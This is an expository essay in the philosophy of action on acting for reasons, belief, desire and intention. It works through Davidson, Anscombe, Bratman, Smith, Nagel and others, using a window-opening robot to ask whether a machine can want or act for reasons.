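# Acting for reasons, wanting, and whether a machine can want

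## Causing a change, acting, and acting for a reason

The philosophy of action is the study of what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to you. Much of it concerns how people, unlike the weather, cause changes for reasons, which they can usually give if asked. On one old account, a rational agent does something because it wants to, or because it believes that doing so will get it something it wants. This account descends from Aristotle's pattern of practical reasoning, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, typically has one premise for the agent's goal and another for how to attain it.

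Engineers can program a machine to cause changes, but it is much less obvious that they can program one to want anything. If the account is right that acting for a reason requires wanting, and machines cannot want, then no machine acts for a reason, even if it causes many changes.

Suppose a person opens a window on a warm afternoon and the room cools. In the next room, a robot opens a window and that room cools by the same amount. The person and the robot have caused the same change, but something more seems to be true of the person, who opened the window for a reason. To say what that is, and whether it could also be true of a robot, we need several distinctions that ordinary speech blurs.

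### From causing a change to acting for a reason

In the widest sense, an agent is anything that causes a change. Acid that dissolves zinc is an agent, and so is a wind that blows a window open. In this sense, agents are almost everywhere, since any two things that affect each other act on each other. Philosophers take this sense seriously, and Alvarez and Hyman devote a section of *Agents and their Actions* to inanimate agency. But the wind has no tendency to get the window open. It may blow the window open in a heatwave or in a frost, and slam it shut a minute later.

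A thermostat behaves so as to reach a result. It switches the cooling on when the room gets too warm and off when it is cool enough, so the room returns to one temperature from many starting points. It is doubtful that anything so simple could want the room to be cool, which makes the thermostat a standard test for theories of desire. Some animals may not be very different. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee in which sensing nectar triggers flight directly, with no desire in between. This bee would try to fly to the nectar even if it had plenty of evidence that an impassable barrier was in the way.

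Acting with an aim takes more flexibility than that. O'Brien's example is a hungry cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog approaching the bird, gives up the chase and lies down in the sun to watch for the dog to move away. The cat is motivated by a desire, or something like one, together with what it perceives, and new information can hold the desire in check. Still, O'Brien supposes that the cat does not treat the dog as a reason to retreat. It finds the dog threatening, and its fear directly causes it to retreat.

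In O'Brien's example, by contrast, a child reaches for an apple, sees a friend frown, and stops because she thinks that the apple is her friend's and that taking it would be wrong. The child acts for a reason, because she takes a fact about the apple to count against what she was about to do. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, draws a similar line between purposive action without awareness of reasons and action that an agent performs because it is aware of reasons for it. Some would say that the cat can act for a reason too. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can have reasons of their own in particular contexts, without full conceptual abilities, so long as they can also make mistakes. If Hurley is right, a machine would not need all the conceptual abilities of O'Brien's child to act for a reason.

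The robot at the window could belong at any of several levels, and we can't tell which from the fact that the room cooled. A motor on a timer would open the window at three o'clock in any weather. A motor with a temperature sensor would work like the thermostat. A robot that moved on to a second window when the first one stuck, and left both shut when there was smoke outside, would look more like the cat. From here on, "agent" means something that acts with an aim, unless the wide sense is specified, and a "rational agent" is an agent that can act for reasons.

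A ladder of levels has the drawback that each thing gets only one place on it. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a profile instead, with five abilities that come in degrees:

- Goal-directedness: aiming for certain states across many situations and keeping to them in the face of disturbance.
- Autonomy: starting to behave without somebody's prompting and, at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
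- Efficacy: affecting the world without another's help.
- Planning: making decisions that depend on one another over time.
- Intentionality: acting for reasons.

Dung treats goal-directedness as the basic ability that anything must have to be an agent. Bacteria have a little of it, because they reliably avoid noxious stimuli. A chess engine has it too, since attributing to it the goal of capturing the opponent's queen helps predict its moves. A pocket calculator has none, because nobody predicts its behavior better by assuming it has the goal of getting sums right.

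On such a profile, the window robot might score high for efficacy, low for planning and zero for intentionality. There may then be no single answer to whether it is "more of an agent" than a bacterium. Dung ranks one system above another overall only if it at least equals the other on every ability and exceeds it on some. Intentionality matters most for the old account, and Dung sets a fairly high bar for it. The system must have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung treats meeting this bar as sufficient for acting for reasons, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

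### Reasons why, and reasons for which

"The robot opened the window because the room was hot" is true, and so is the same sentence about the person, but "because" covers two different relations. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which an agent acts. In his example, he misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping explains his absence, but it is not a consideration he acted on. If he went to a doctor because he kept oversleeping, he would be acting on that consideration.

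There are reasons why the robot opened the window. Its programming is what Sandis calls a structuring cause, and the heat its sensor registered is a triggering cause. Together they may explain the movement completely. The person's act has causes of this kind too (perhaps she slept badly and the heat bothered her more than usual). We would still have to show that the robot acted in the light of a consideration that it took to favour opening the window.

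A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent acts on. A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an act, whether or not anybody acts on it. If the room is stuffy and the air outside is fresh, there is a normative reason to open the window even if everyone in the room is asleep. Watkins, in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, describes the standard picture as one on which only agents can have normative reasons, so nothing could count in favour of the wind's opening the window, however welcome the result.

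Motivating and normative reasons can differ when someone is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes Iago's lie that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, but no normative reason favours the killing, since she is innocent and infidelity would hardly have justified murder anyway. His belief in the lie explains what he did, but as he decides, he is thinking about Desdemona's conduct, not his own beliefs. Some philosophers would call her supposed infidelity only an "apparent" reason. The looser sense, in which Othello did act for a reason, is more convenient here.

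This way of speaking also distinguishes wants from reasons. The person's motivating reason for opening the window is that the room is hot. Her wanting a cooler room is a state she is in, and in the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy such a state is not itself a motivating reason. The old account is compatible with this, because it can treat the want as a condition that must be met before the heat can be anybody's reason for opening a window.

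A "rational agent", in the sense used here, is one whose actions can be rationally assessed, even if it chooses badly. Economists and AI researchers often reserve the term for something that chooses well. The opposite of "rational" here is "arational", rather than "irrational", and it describes things outside rational assessment altogether, such as digestion or the weather. Suppose that the person opens the window to cool the room when the street is hotter than the room, and that she could have found this out by glancing at the thermometer outside. She has acted for a bad reason, and we can criticise her for it in a way that we cannot criticise the wind. She is still a rational agent, and a robot would not have to be wise, or even sensible, to be one.

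### Belief and desire

A belief is a state of taking something to be so. A desire, or want (the words are interchangeable here), is a state of wanting something to be so or wanting to do something. According to O'Brien, a desire's main function is to represent a way things could be and to motivate behaviour that will make them that way, whereas a belief's function is to represent how things are. A person who wants a cooler room will typically act to cool it, find the heat unpleasant, and keep thinking about opening the window. Theories of desire disagree about which of these effects, if any, is essential.

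Since Elizabeth Anscombe's work in the 1950s, philosophers have described the difference between belief and desire as one of direction of fit. If a person believes that a window is shut when it is open, her belief is wrong and she ought to change it. If she wants the window open when it is shut, nothing need be wrong with her desire, and the window has to be opened to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperatives.

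The comparison is easier to grasp than to state precisely. It might mean that beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. Or it might mean that the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause the states of the world that fulfil them. Philosophers have not settled on either reading. The choice could matter a good deal for a robot, because an engineer can inspect what causes what inside a machine more easily than they can determine what ought to conform to what.

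A desire is intrinsic when we want something for its own sake, and instrumental when we want it as a means to something else. One desire can be both. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The person at the window probably wants comfort intrinsically, and wants the window open only as a means to it.

### The wanting condition

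These terms let us state the core of the old account as a claim we can test. An agent does something for a reason only if it wants to do it or believes that doing it will bring about something it wants. We can call this the wanting condition.

The person at the window can meet this condition in two ways. She may open the window simply because she wants to. She might like the swing of the old frame and the noise of the street, and would open it even if the room were already cool. More likely, she opens it because she believes this will cool the room.

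On the old account, belief alone is never enough to explain an action, even in the more likely case. A shivering colleague in the same room may believe just as firmly as she does that opening the window will cool it, yet leave the window shut. Since they share the belief but act differently, something else must explain the difference, and on this account it is that she wants the room cooler and he does not. Petersson makes the general point that desires set an agent's goals, so beliefs can have only a subordinate role.

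The example of the shivering colleague does not prove the account, though. The two people may also differ in a belief, for instance about whether a cooler room would be good, and philosophers who doubt that acting for a reason requires a want can try to argue from that difference.

The two routes are also less separate than they look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational being that wants one thing for its own sake, and concludes that another would make the first more likely, will come to want the second too. Other things being equal, the new desire is stronger the more the agent wants the end and the more useful the means appears. So by the time the person has her hand on the latch, she does want to open the window, though not for its own sake.

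Some details of wording matter for machines. "Something it wants" must refer to an outcome that the agent actually wants and believes the act will secure. It isn't enough for the agent to believe that it has such a want. "Secure" must also cover more than causing, because someone who opens the window for a hot guest may do it as an instance of being a good host, not as a means to being one later. "Only if" makes wanting necessary, not sufficient. Explaining how a want and a belief must combine to produce an act done for a reason takes a further theory, and the best known is Donald Davidson's, from 1963.

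The argument about machines then runs as follows.

1. An agent does something for a reason only if it wants to do it or believes that doing it will secure something it wants.
2. In either case the agent wants something.
3. A rational agent is an agent that can do things for reasons.
4. So a rational agent must be able to want.
5. Engineers can program a machine to cause changes.
6. A thing can cause changes without wanting anything, as acid and wind do.
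7. So the power to cause changes does not make a machine a rational agent. It is one only if it can also want.

The conclusion follows, but it is conditional and leaves open the possibility that a machine can want. Anyone who argues that the robot is not a rational agent because it only does what its program makes it do must also assume that a program cannot supply a want. A want alone would not make the robot a rational agent, since O'Brien's cat has desires, or something like them, but takes nothing as a reason.

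Whether the robot at the window could be a rational agent therefore depends on four questions. One is whether acting for a reason requires a want at all, since everything after step 1 depends on it. Another is what a want is. Dung uses "wants" in a sense so minimal that bacteria have them, and a decent window robot would too. If wanting requires pleasure and displeasure, the robot is much less likely to have wants.

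Another question is whether a want still counts if a designer put it there. At a May 2026 symposium summarised in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre contrasted agents that pursue their own ends with AI systems whose goals come from outside. Jeff Sebo, another philosopher on the panel, warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, who are themselves shaped by biology and upbringing.

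The remaining question is whether any actual machine wants anything, judged by whatever standard the answers to the other questions provide. The speakers Facal reports also disagreed about this. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that today's large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have any desires. The ethicist Dominic Martin, who counts goals and preferences as motivational states, suggested that the threshold for agency may be lower than people often assume.

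## How a want and a belief together produce an action

A man thinks that walks are good after lunch, sees that he has eaten lunch, and takes a walk. In this example from Aristotle, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the reasoning ends in the walk itself rather than a statement about walks. Philosophers call this pattern a practical syllogism. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, argued that modern readers had mistaken it for a proof of what one ought to do. On her reading, the reasoning starts from something the man wants, but "I want" is not one of its premises, because he is thinking about walks and lunch, not his own state of mind.

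In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that our passions give us our aims, and that we use reasoning to learn which causes have which effects, and so how to reach those aims. But this doesn't explain exactly which want has to go with which belief, or how the pair is related to the movement that follows. Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening paper of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), addresses both questions.

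### Primary reasons

Davidson argues that whenever someone does something for a reason, we can identify a pair of states, which he calls the primary reason. One is a favourable attitude to acts of a certain kind, and the other is a belief that this act is of that kind. The person at the window favours acts that cool the room, and she believes that opening this window is one. Her want is general, since opening either window, now or in five minutes, would satisfy it equally well. Her belief connects that want to one particular act.

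Reasons also explain acts only under certain descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one act. His wanting the light on explains his flipping the switch but not his alerting the prowler. In full, then, a primary reason for an act, under a description, consists of a favourable attitude to acts with some property and a belief that the act, under that description, has the property.

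Davidson calls the attitude a "pro attitude", a term that covers urges, moral views, economic prejudices and passing fancies. The agent need not think the act worthwhile. Davidson suggests that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and not believe, even when he gives in, that it would be worth doing. He grants that "wanting" in the ordinary sense is too narrow to cover every pro attitude, so his condition is slightly weaker than the wanting condition. The two coincide only if we stretch "want" to cover them all, as he thinks we naturally can. Some philosophers argue that a person can act from duty without wanting anything, even in this stretched sense.

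It is also hard to say how a want enters into reasoning. In a later essay, "Intending", Davidson imagines someone who adds sage to a stew to improve its taste. Nothing interesting follows from "adding sage will improve the taste" and "I improve the taste". "I want to improve the taste" is no better, because it describes the cook's desire rather than giving the cook a premise to reason from. Davidson settles on "it is desirable to improve the taste", which, together with the belief about sage, implies that adding sage is desirable. So he agrees with Anscombe that "I want" is not a premise, and he thinks the natural way to express the want is as a value judgement.

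### Why "because" seems to be causal

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a cream soda and believes he can get that there too. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson holds that the difference between such pairs must be causal. Larry's wanting a haircut, together with his belief, caused him to go, and his wanting a soda did not. If we leave out causation, we have only considerations that would make the trip reasonable, and these include the soda.

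Many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, which traces the fall and rise of the causal view, Davidson was mainly responsible for ending that consensus. One of his opponents, A. I. Melden, had argued that wanting or intending to do something can't cause the action, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn unless they want or intend to signal. Davidson replied that whether one event causes another doesn't depend on how we describe them, but whether they are logically connected does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses sunburn as a comparison. A burn counts as sunburn only if exposure to the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still two separate things.

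Another objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects wants with acts. Davidson agreed that there is no such law, but argued that the law covering a cause and its effect may use quite different concepts from the ones we use to describe them. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Some law must cover the two events, but nobody would expect it to mention newspaper pages. Similarly, the laws covering reasons and actions might be neurological, chemical or physical. If this is right, a complete physical explanation of the robot's movements would not show that it had no reason to open the window, just as a complete neurological explanation would not show this of the person.

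Davidson recommends the causal account because he sees no other satisfactory explanation of the "because" that links a reason to an action, so his opponents can answer him by producing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an alternative from Löhrer and Sehon. Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, and would not have eaten it if it had not been healthy, then she ate it for her health. On this view, the goal-directed structure of Mary's action makes these conditionals true, not any causal relation. But it is hard to see what that structure could be if nothing in Mary makes a difference to what she eats, and a causalist will say that anything that makes such a difference is a cause.

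### The climber who lets go

Even if reasons must be causes, a want and a belief can cause an act that the agent does not do for a reason. Davidson gave the standard example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. They would have made letting go reasonable from his point of view, and they caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally.

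Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The natural response is that the want and the belief must cause the act "in the right way", but it is very hard to say what the right way is without using the idea of acting for a reason, which is what we are trying to explain. We might add a step, and require that the climber's want and belief first cause him to want to loosen his hold. Davidson points out that we'd then have to explain both how the first want and the belief caused the second want and how the second want caused his hand to open. His nerves could interfere at either point. Davidson despaired of completing the analysis, and had never claimed that whenever a primary reason causes an act, the person acts for that reason.

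Other causal chains go wrong outside the agent. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. We can rule out this case by requiring that events roughly follow the agent's plan, which didn't involve the pigs. That requirement doesn't help with the climber, because his chain goes wrong between his want and the movement of his hand, and people don't usually plan that part.

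A more promising repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Peacocke, Bishop and Smith among others, requires the movement to respond to conditions. The climber's hand would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had realised that a safety latch fastened it to his hips, whereas someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted. Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on what guides it while it is happening, not on what came before it.

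The sensitivity requirement handles the climber case well, and engineers could test whether a robot meets it by making the window stick. But a thermostat also responds to changing conditions. Sensitivity is evidence that something is controlling the movement, but we would still have to show that a want is controlling it. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

A want and a belief can fail to produce an action. Davidson notes that someone may want an end, believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, and not connect the two, just as people often fail to draw conclusions from what they believe. The belief-desire model therefore explains acts afterwards better than it predicts them.

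### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe thought it hopeless to look for the right causal connection between an agent's want and belief and the action. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, quotes her later argument that even if someone found this connection, we could still ask whether the agent had acted for the sake of the end.

On Anscombe's own account, an act is intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, just as "none" is an acceptable answer to "How much money do you have in your pocket?" But some replies, such as "I didn't know I was doing that", show that the question does not apply. Singh imagines spraying a lawn with grass killer in the belief that it is weed killer. There is a reason for spraying the lawn, but none for spraying grass killer on it.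 The question also does not apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk of the body as one falls asleep, or where the reply gives only evidence or a cause. If we asked the climber why he let go, he could say only that the thought had unnerved him, which is a cause and not a reason.

Where the question "Why?" does apply, we can often ask it again about the answer. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down because he is operating a pump. He is operating the pump to replenish the water supply of a house, and he is replenishing it with poisoned water to poison the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing and his aim in doing what was described before. Anscombe is describing an order in the act itself, and does not suppose that these steps pass through his mind one after another. On Singh's reading, the man's understanding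 of what he is doing is part of what makes it that act, not a separate event that sets his arm moving.

Anscombe still gives wanting a central place. Practical reasoning starts from something wanted, and we can keep asking what the person wants it for until they tell us what is desirable about it. She and Davidson disagree about how the want is connected to the act, so the wanting condition could hold even if Davidson's causal thesis is false.

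On Anscombe's account, Larry went to the barber for a haircut because that is how he understood his trip. This works only if Larry cannot be wrong about his reason for going. Davidson describes someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way, and says that the poisoner may be wrong about which motive led to the act. Singh concludes that Anscombe must deny that such mistakes are possible, and Anscombe did deny that a person could discover an unknown reason through psychoanalysis. This is hard to accept, since most of us have at some time been wrong about why we did something. Singh defends Anscombe by arguing that the psychological evidence may not show what philosophers have taken it to show. Anscombe's account may not escape the climber's problem either, as Singh cites an argument by Paul that non-causal theories face a similar difficulty.

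The two accounts imply different tests for a machine. For Davidson, the robot would need a pro attitude and a belief, and these would have to cause its arm's movement in the right way. For Anscombe, it would need to know without observation what it was doing, so a robot that found out by reading its own log would fail.

### From the end to the means

Both accounts assume that someone who wants a cool room, and thinks opening the window would cool it, will have some inclination to open the window. Thomas Nagel thought this needed explaining. Thirst may move someone to drink, but why should it move them to put a coin in a slot? The belief that the coin will produce a drink does not obviously explain this, because we still have to say how the belief combines with the thirst.

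Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, sets out Christine Korsgaard's objection to the answer that human beings are simply made to be motivated to take the means to their ends. If this is only a fact about human psychology, we can imagine beings who work out the means to their ends as well as we do but have no motivation to take them, or who are even drawn to whatever would frustrate their ends. These beings would seem irrational, not merely unusual. Nagel and Korsgaard conclude that the step from end to means requires a principle of reason, which can motivate a rational agent independently of its desires. If they are right, the old account fails even in the cases that seem to suit it best, such as buying a drink, because these too would involve motivation that did not come from a want.

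Finlay replies that there is no step to explain between wanting an end and being motivated towards the means. Nagel and Korsgaard accept that wanting an end involves motivation towards it. Many ends, such as a parent's wish for their children to be happy, are states of affairs rather than things anyone can do, so this must be motivation to bring the end about. Believing that an act is a means to an end is just believing that it is a way of bringing the end about, or part of one. Motivation towards the end is therefore already motivation towards the believed means. Korsgaard's beings, who see the means but have no motivation towards them, would not really want their ends.

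People often want things and do nothing about them, which is an obvious difficulty for this account. Finlay's example is Jason, who desires his brother's wife but never acts on the desire. Finlay locates the motivation in Jason's mental activity. When Jason considers a job abroad, he may briefly count the distance from her as a reason to refuse, and then recoil from the thought. Even a fleeting search for means is a step towards an end. People may also not act on a want because another want is stronger, as when a thirsty person walks away from a vending machine because their only coins are prized commemorative quarters.

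If Finlay is right, the person at the window can open it without first coming to want to open it. Her want for a cool room is enough, together with her belief that opening the window will cool the room. The wanting condition allows for this, because it is met if she believes the act will secure something she wants.

The argument works well against Nagel and Korsgaard, who share its first premise. It is weaker against someone who thinks that wanting is essentially about pleasure or learning from reward. For them, the link between wanting an end and pursuing the means might again be an accident of psychology, and Finlay accepts that the explanation fails if motivation is not essential to desire. Wanting also differs from intending. Someone who merely wants a soda can reasonably keep their quarters, but someone who firmly intends to buy one, and knows that it takes a quarter, seems irrational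 if they refuse to spend it. Many philosophers think that a rational principle applies to intending. Finlay doubts it, but the argument about wanting does not settle the matter.

### Strengths of wants and degrees of belief

So far each act has had one want and one belief behind it. But the person at the window may also dislike noise, own a fan, and be unsure whether either the fan or the window will cool the room. Davidson noted that any serious theory for predicting actions from reasons must evaluate the relative force of different desires and beliefs. A practical syllogism can't do this, because it presents an act in the light of a single reason. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, does it with numbers. The expected value of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the probability of each outcome times its worth:

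EV(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × worth(outcome)

The probabilities stand for the agent's degrees of belief and the worths for the strength of her wants. Suppose a cool room is worth 10 to her and a hot one 0. If she opens the window, the room will cool with probability 0.8, and the noise will subtract 3 whether it cools or not. The outcome is then worth 7 if the room cools and −3 if it stays hot, so the expected value is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5. If she turns on the fan, the room will cool with probability 0.4, and the hum will subtract 0.5 either way, so the expected value is 0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 3.5. If she does nothing, the room will cool with probability 0.1, so the expected value is 0.1 × 10 = 1. She should open the window, because that has the highest expected value.

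Now suppose that cooling the room is worth nothing to her, perhaps because she is about to leave.

| Act | Chance of cooling | Cost | Value if cooling is worth 10 | Value if cooling is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the window | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| Turn on the fan | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Doing nothing is now the best choice, although her beliefs about the window and the fan haven't changed. The fan is best when cooling is worth between about 1.7 and 6.25, and the window is best above that. Psychologists test animals in the same way, by changing what an outcome is worth to them and watching whether they still work for it. A change of belief can alter the choice too. If she learned that the street was hotter than the room, and her probability that the window would work fell to 0.1, the window's value would drop to −2 and the fan would be the better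 choice.

The formula identifies the best action from her own point of view, which may not be the one she takes. Davidson allows that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best. She might judge that she ought to open the window and still sit by the fan instead.

Economists call an assignment of worths to outcomes a utility function. A robot's behaviour may maximise some utility function without the robot wanting what that function ranks highly, because it is too easy to find a function that fits. For example, a motor on a timer might open a window at three o'clock in any weather. If we assign a worth of 1 to the window's opening at three and 0 to everything else, the motor maximises this function. But the function only redescribes what the motor does, as would a similar function for acid dissolving zinc.

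Even if an agent does want something, a single choice doesn't show what it wants. Someone who didn't care about cooling, but enjoyed street noise enough to give it a worth of 3, would open the window too. Observing more choices in more varied conditions narrows the possibilities. A utility function that kept predicting a robot's behaviour in new conditions would be much better evidence of a want than one fitted to behaviour we had already seen. Some philosophers hold that a robot has a want if attributing that want to it successfully predicts its behaviour, and that nothing more is required. But in 1963 Davidson argued that we can't define desires by the actions they rationalise, because desires also show in feelings and in other actions. And if reasons are causes, then something in the agent that corresponds to the worths has to help produce the behaviour, and the timer has nothing that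 corresponds to the worth of an open window.

### Intention as a third state

Suppose that the street is louder, so that the noise counts for 4.5 against the window. The window and the fan now have the same value, 3.5. The person can still decide on the window, and once she has, the question is settled. Her wants and her beliefs about the two options haven't changed, but she is in a new state, which Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls an intention. He argues that we cannot reduce it to desires and beliefs.

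Davidson at first thought no such state was needed. In 1963 he treated "the intention with which" someone acts as a way of redescribing the act in terms of its primary reason. He later found cases that this account did not fit. A person may intend to build a squirrel house, for instance, without ever doing anything about it, so there is no act to redescribe. He came to regard intending as the basic notion.

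In Bratman's theory, intentions have two main functions. They settle what to do, which matters because people don't have time to deliberate forever. They also organise later planning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has chosen Daytona Beach over Poughkeepsie for a holiday can then decide how long to stay and which hotel to book. Both functions depend on the intention resisting reconsideration, since there is no point in booking a hotel if you expect to change your mind.

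Intentions, unlike desires, also have to fit together. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he can't do both. But he would be irrational if he intended to do both, because no plan consistent with his beliefs could include both.

Bratman argues that we can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chances of hitting one. He hits the first target, through skill and in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. If he had intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying just as hard for both. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together,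 which is irrational, yet his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target. He may have intended only to try for each.

In what Velleman called the standard story of action, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement. This helps a little with the climber, because he never formed an intention to let go. But an intention could also unnerve a climber and make him let go, so we still need an account of the right way for an intention to cause a movement.

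Some philosophers doubt that we need intention as a third state besides belief and desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tenenbaum argues that every intentional action takes time, and that the same rational requirements apply to someone carrying out a plan as to someone partway through an action. If so, a person who decides at noon to open the window at three needs nothing more to hold her to that plan than she would need to finish opening a window she had already begun to open. Engineers have nevertheless built software that represents intentions separately from beliefs and desires.

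## Whether acting for a reason always requires a want

The belief-desire model and decision theory both assume that there is a want behind every act done for a reason. The example of the shivering colleague did not show this, because he and the person at the window might differ only in what they believe about the value of a cool room. Michael Smith argued that there must always be a want in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), whose title refers to Hume's view that nothing moves us to act without a desire.

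### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Smith's argument has three premises.

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

It follows that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire. Smith uses "motivating reason" for the state of mind that moves an agent, not for the consideration she acts on. In the terms used here, premise 1 amounts to the claim that anyone who acts on a consideration has some goal in doing so. This is plausible, because if the person had no goal in opening the window, not even to have it open, the heat would explain her movement only in the way it explains why a metal rail expands.

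Premise 2 applies the idea of direction of fit to goals. If the person's goal is a cool room and she notices that the room is hot, she learns that she still has something to do, but this gives her no cause to give up the goal.

Premise 3 relies on the idea of a state that the world must fit, which Smith explains causally. When a person perceives that a room is not cool, a belief that it is cool tends to disappear, while a desire that it be cool tends to persist and disposes her to cool it. On this account a desire need not involve any feeling. Smith thinks this is an advantage, since people can want something for years while feeling nothing about it most of the time.

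These tendencies have exceptions. A stubborn person's belief may survive much contrary evidence, and a football supporter's desire for the championship may fade after repeated defeats. A more serious difficulty is that one state might have both tendencies. Suppose the person judges that opening the window is right, and this judgement itself moves her to open it. The judgement would be both a belief about what is right and a state that disposes her to change the world. Philosophers call such a hypothetical state a "besire".

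Smith replied, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that one half can always exist without the other. A depressed person may lose all inclination to see her friends but still judge that she ought to. If she can lose the inclination and keep the judgement, they must be two states. But an opponent can say that depression blocks the judgement's normal effect, just as damp can stop a match from lighting without showing that dry matches contain an extra ingredient.

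Intentions also cause trouble for premise 3. If the person intends to open the window at three, her intention persists while the window is shut and disposes her to open it, so by Smith's test it is a desire. Bratman holds that it isn't. Smith anticipated this kind of worry and wrote that if "desire" is too narrow a word, Humeans can use "pro-attitude" for any state that the world must fit, and claim that every motivating reason includes a pro-attitude. This protects the argument, but the argument then shows only that acting for a reason requires some state that sets a goal. It leaves open whether that state is more like thirst or more like the conclusion of an argument.

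### Wants that follow from seeing a reason

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel granted that whenever someone acts for a reason, we can say that she wants something, but he denied that the want always explains why the reason moves her. Some desires, such as hunger, come over us. We arrive at others through decision or deliberation, and Nagel called these "motivated" desires.

Suppose it is a cool morning, and the person knows that her bedroom will be unbearable tonight unless she opens the window now. She isn't hot and doesn't crave cool air, but she opens the window because she sees that she will have a reason to want a cool room later. She does want the bedroom to be cool tonight, but on Nagel's view she wants this because she sees a reason for it, and to say that she wants it is only to say that the reason has moved her.

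A Humean will reply that the thought of tonight would not move her to act unless she already had a standing want to be comfortable in the future, and that someone without that want could have the same thought and do nothing. Nagel would say that such a person was failing to respond to a reason, not just lacking a taste that others have. Examples are unlikely to settle this, because the Humean can suppose a standing want whenever somebody acts on a consideration, and Nagel's side can suppose irrationality whenever somebody ignores one.

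If Nagel is right, the wanting condition still holds, because it requires only that a want be present. But it becomes much less useful as a test, because if seeing a reason can produce a want, a machine that could see reasons would not need anyone to give it wants first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that decision theory covers how an agent can satisfy its preferences but not where those preferences should come from. According to the paper, human preferences derive from values and reasons.

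T. M. Scanlon went further in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). When a thirsty man drinks, his throat feels dry, he believes that a drink would relieve this pleasantly, and he takes the coming pleasure to count in favour of drinking. Scanlon argued that this last state, taking something to be a reason, is what motivates him, and that we do not need to add a desire to explain why he drinks. He still accepted one kind of desire, which consists in attention. For example, a person's thoughts may keep returning to the features of a new computer as if they were reasons to buy it, even though on reflection she thinks they are not.

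The obvious objection is that two people can agree that something is a reason to act while only one of them is moved by it. Scanlon answers that a rational person who judges that she has a compelling reason to act normally forms the intention to act, and that the judgement is enough to explain the intention. Smith could reply that if the judgement persists while the window is shut and disposes her to open it, it passes his test for a desire. Part of the dispute is then about the word "desire", but there is still a real question about whether the state that sets our goals responds to evidence in the way that beliefs do.

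### The man who turns on radios

In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else, and he sees no good in a radio's being on. Quinn asks whether this state would make it even slightly reasonable for him to turn on the radio in front of him, and it seems that it would not.

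The radio man's state fits Smith's account of desire well. It persists when he perceives that a radio is off, and it disposes him to change that. If it gives him no reason to act, then states of this kind can't be what make ordinary actions reasonable. Quinn thought the missing element was a view of the radio's being on as good. In *Reasons for Action*, Esterhazy (2013) draws the same conclusion using Peter Railton's terms, arguing that a "low-brow" desire, which involves no evaluation of its object, cannot make sense of what we do.

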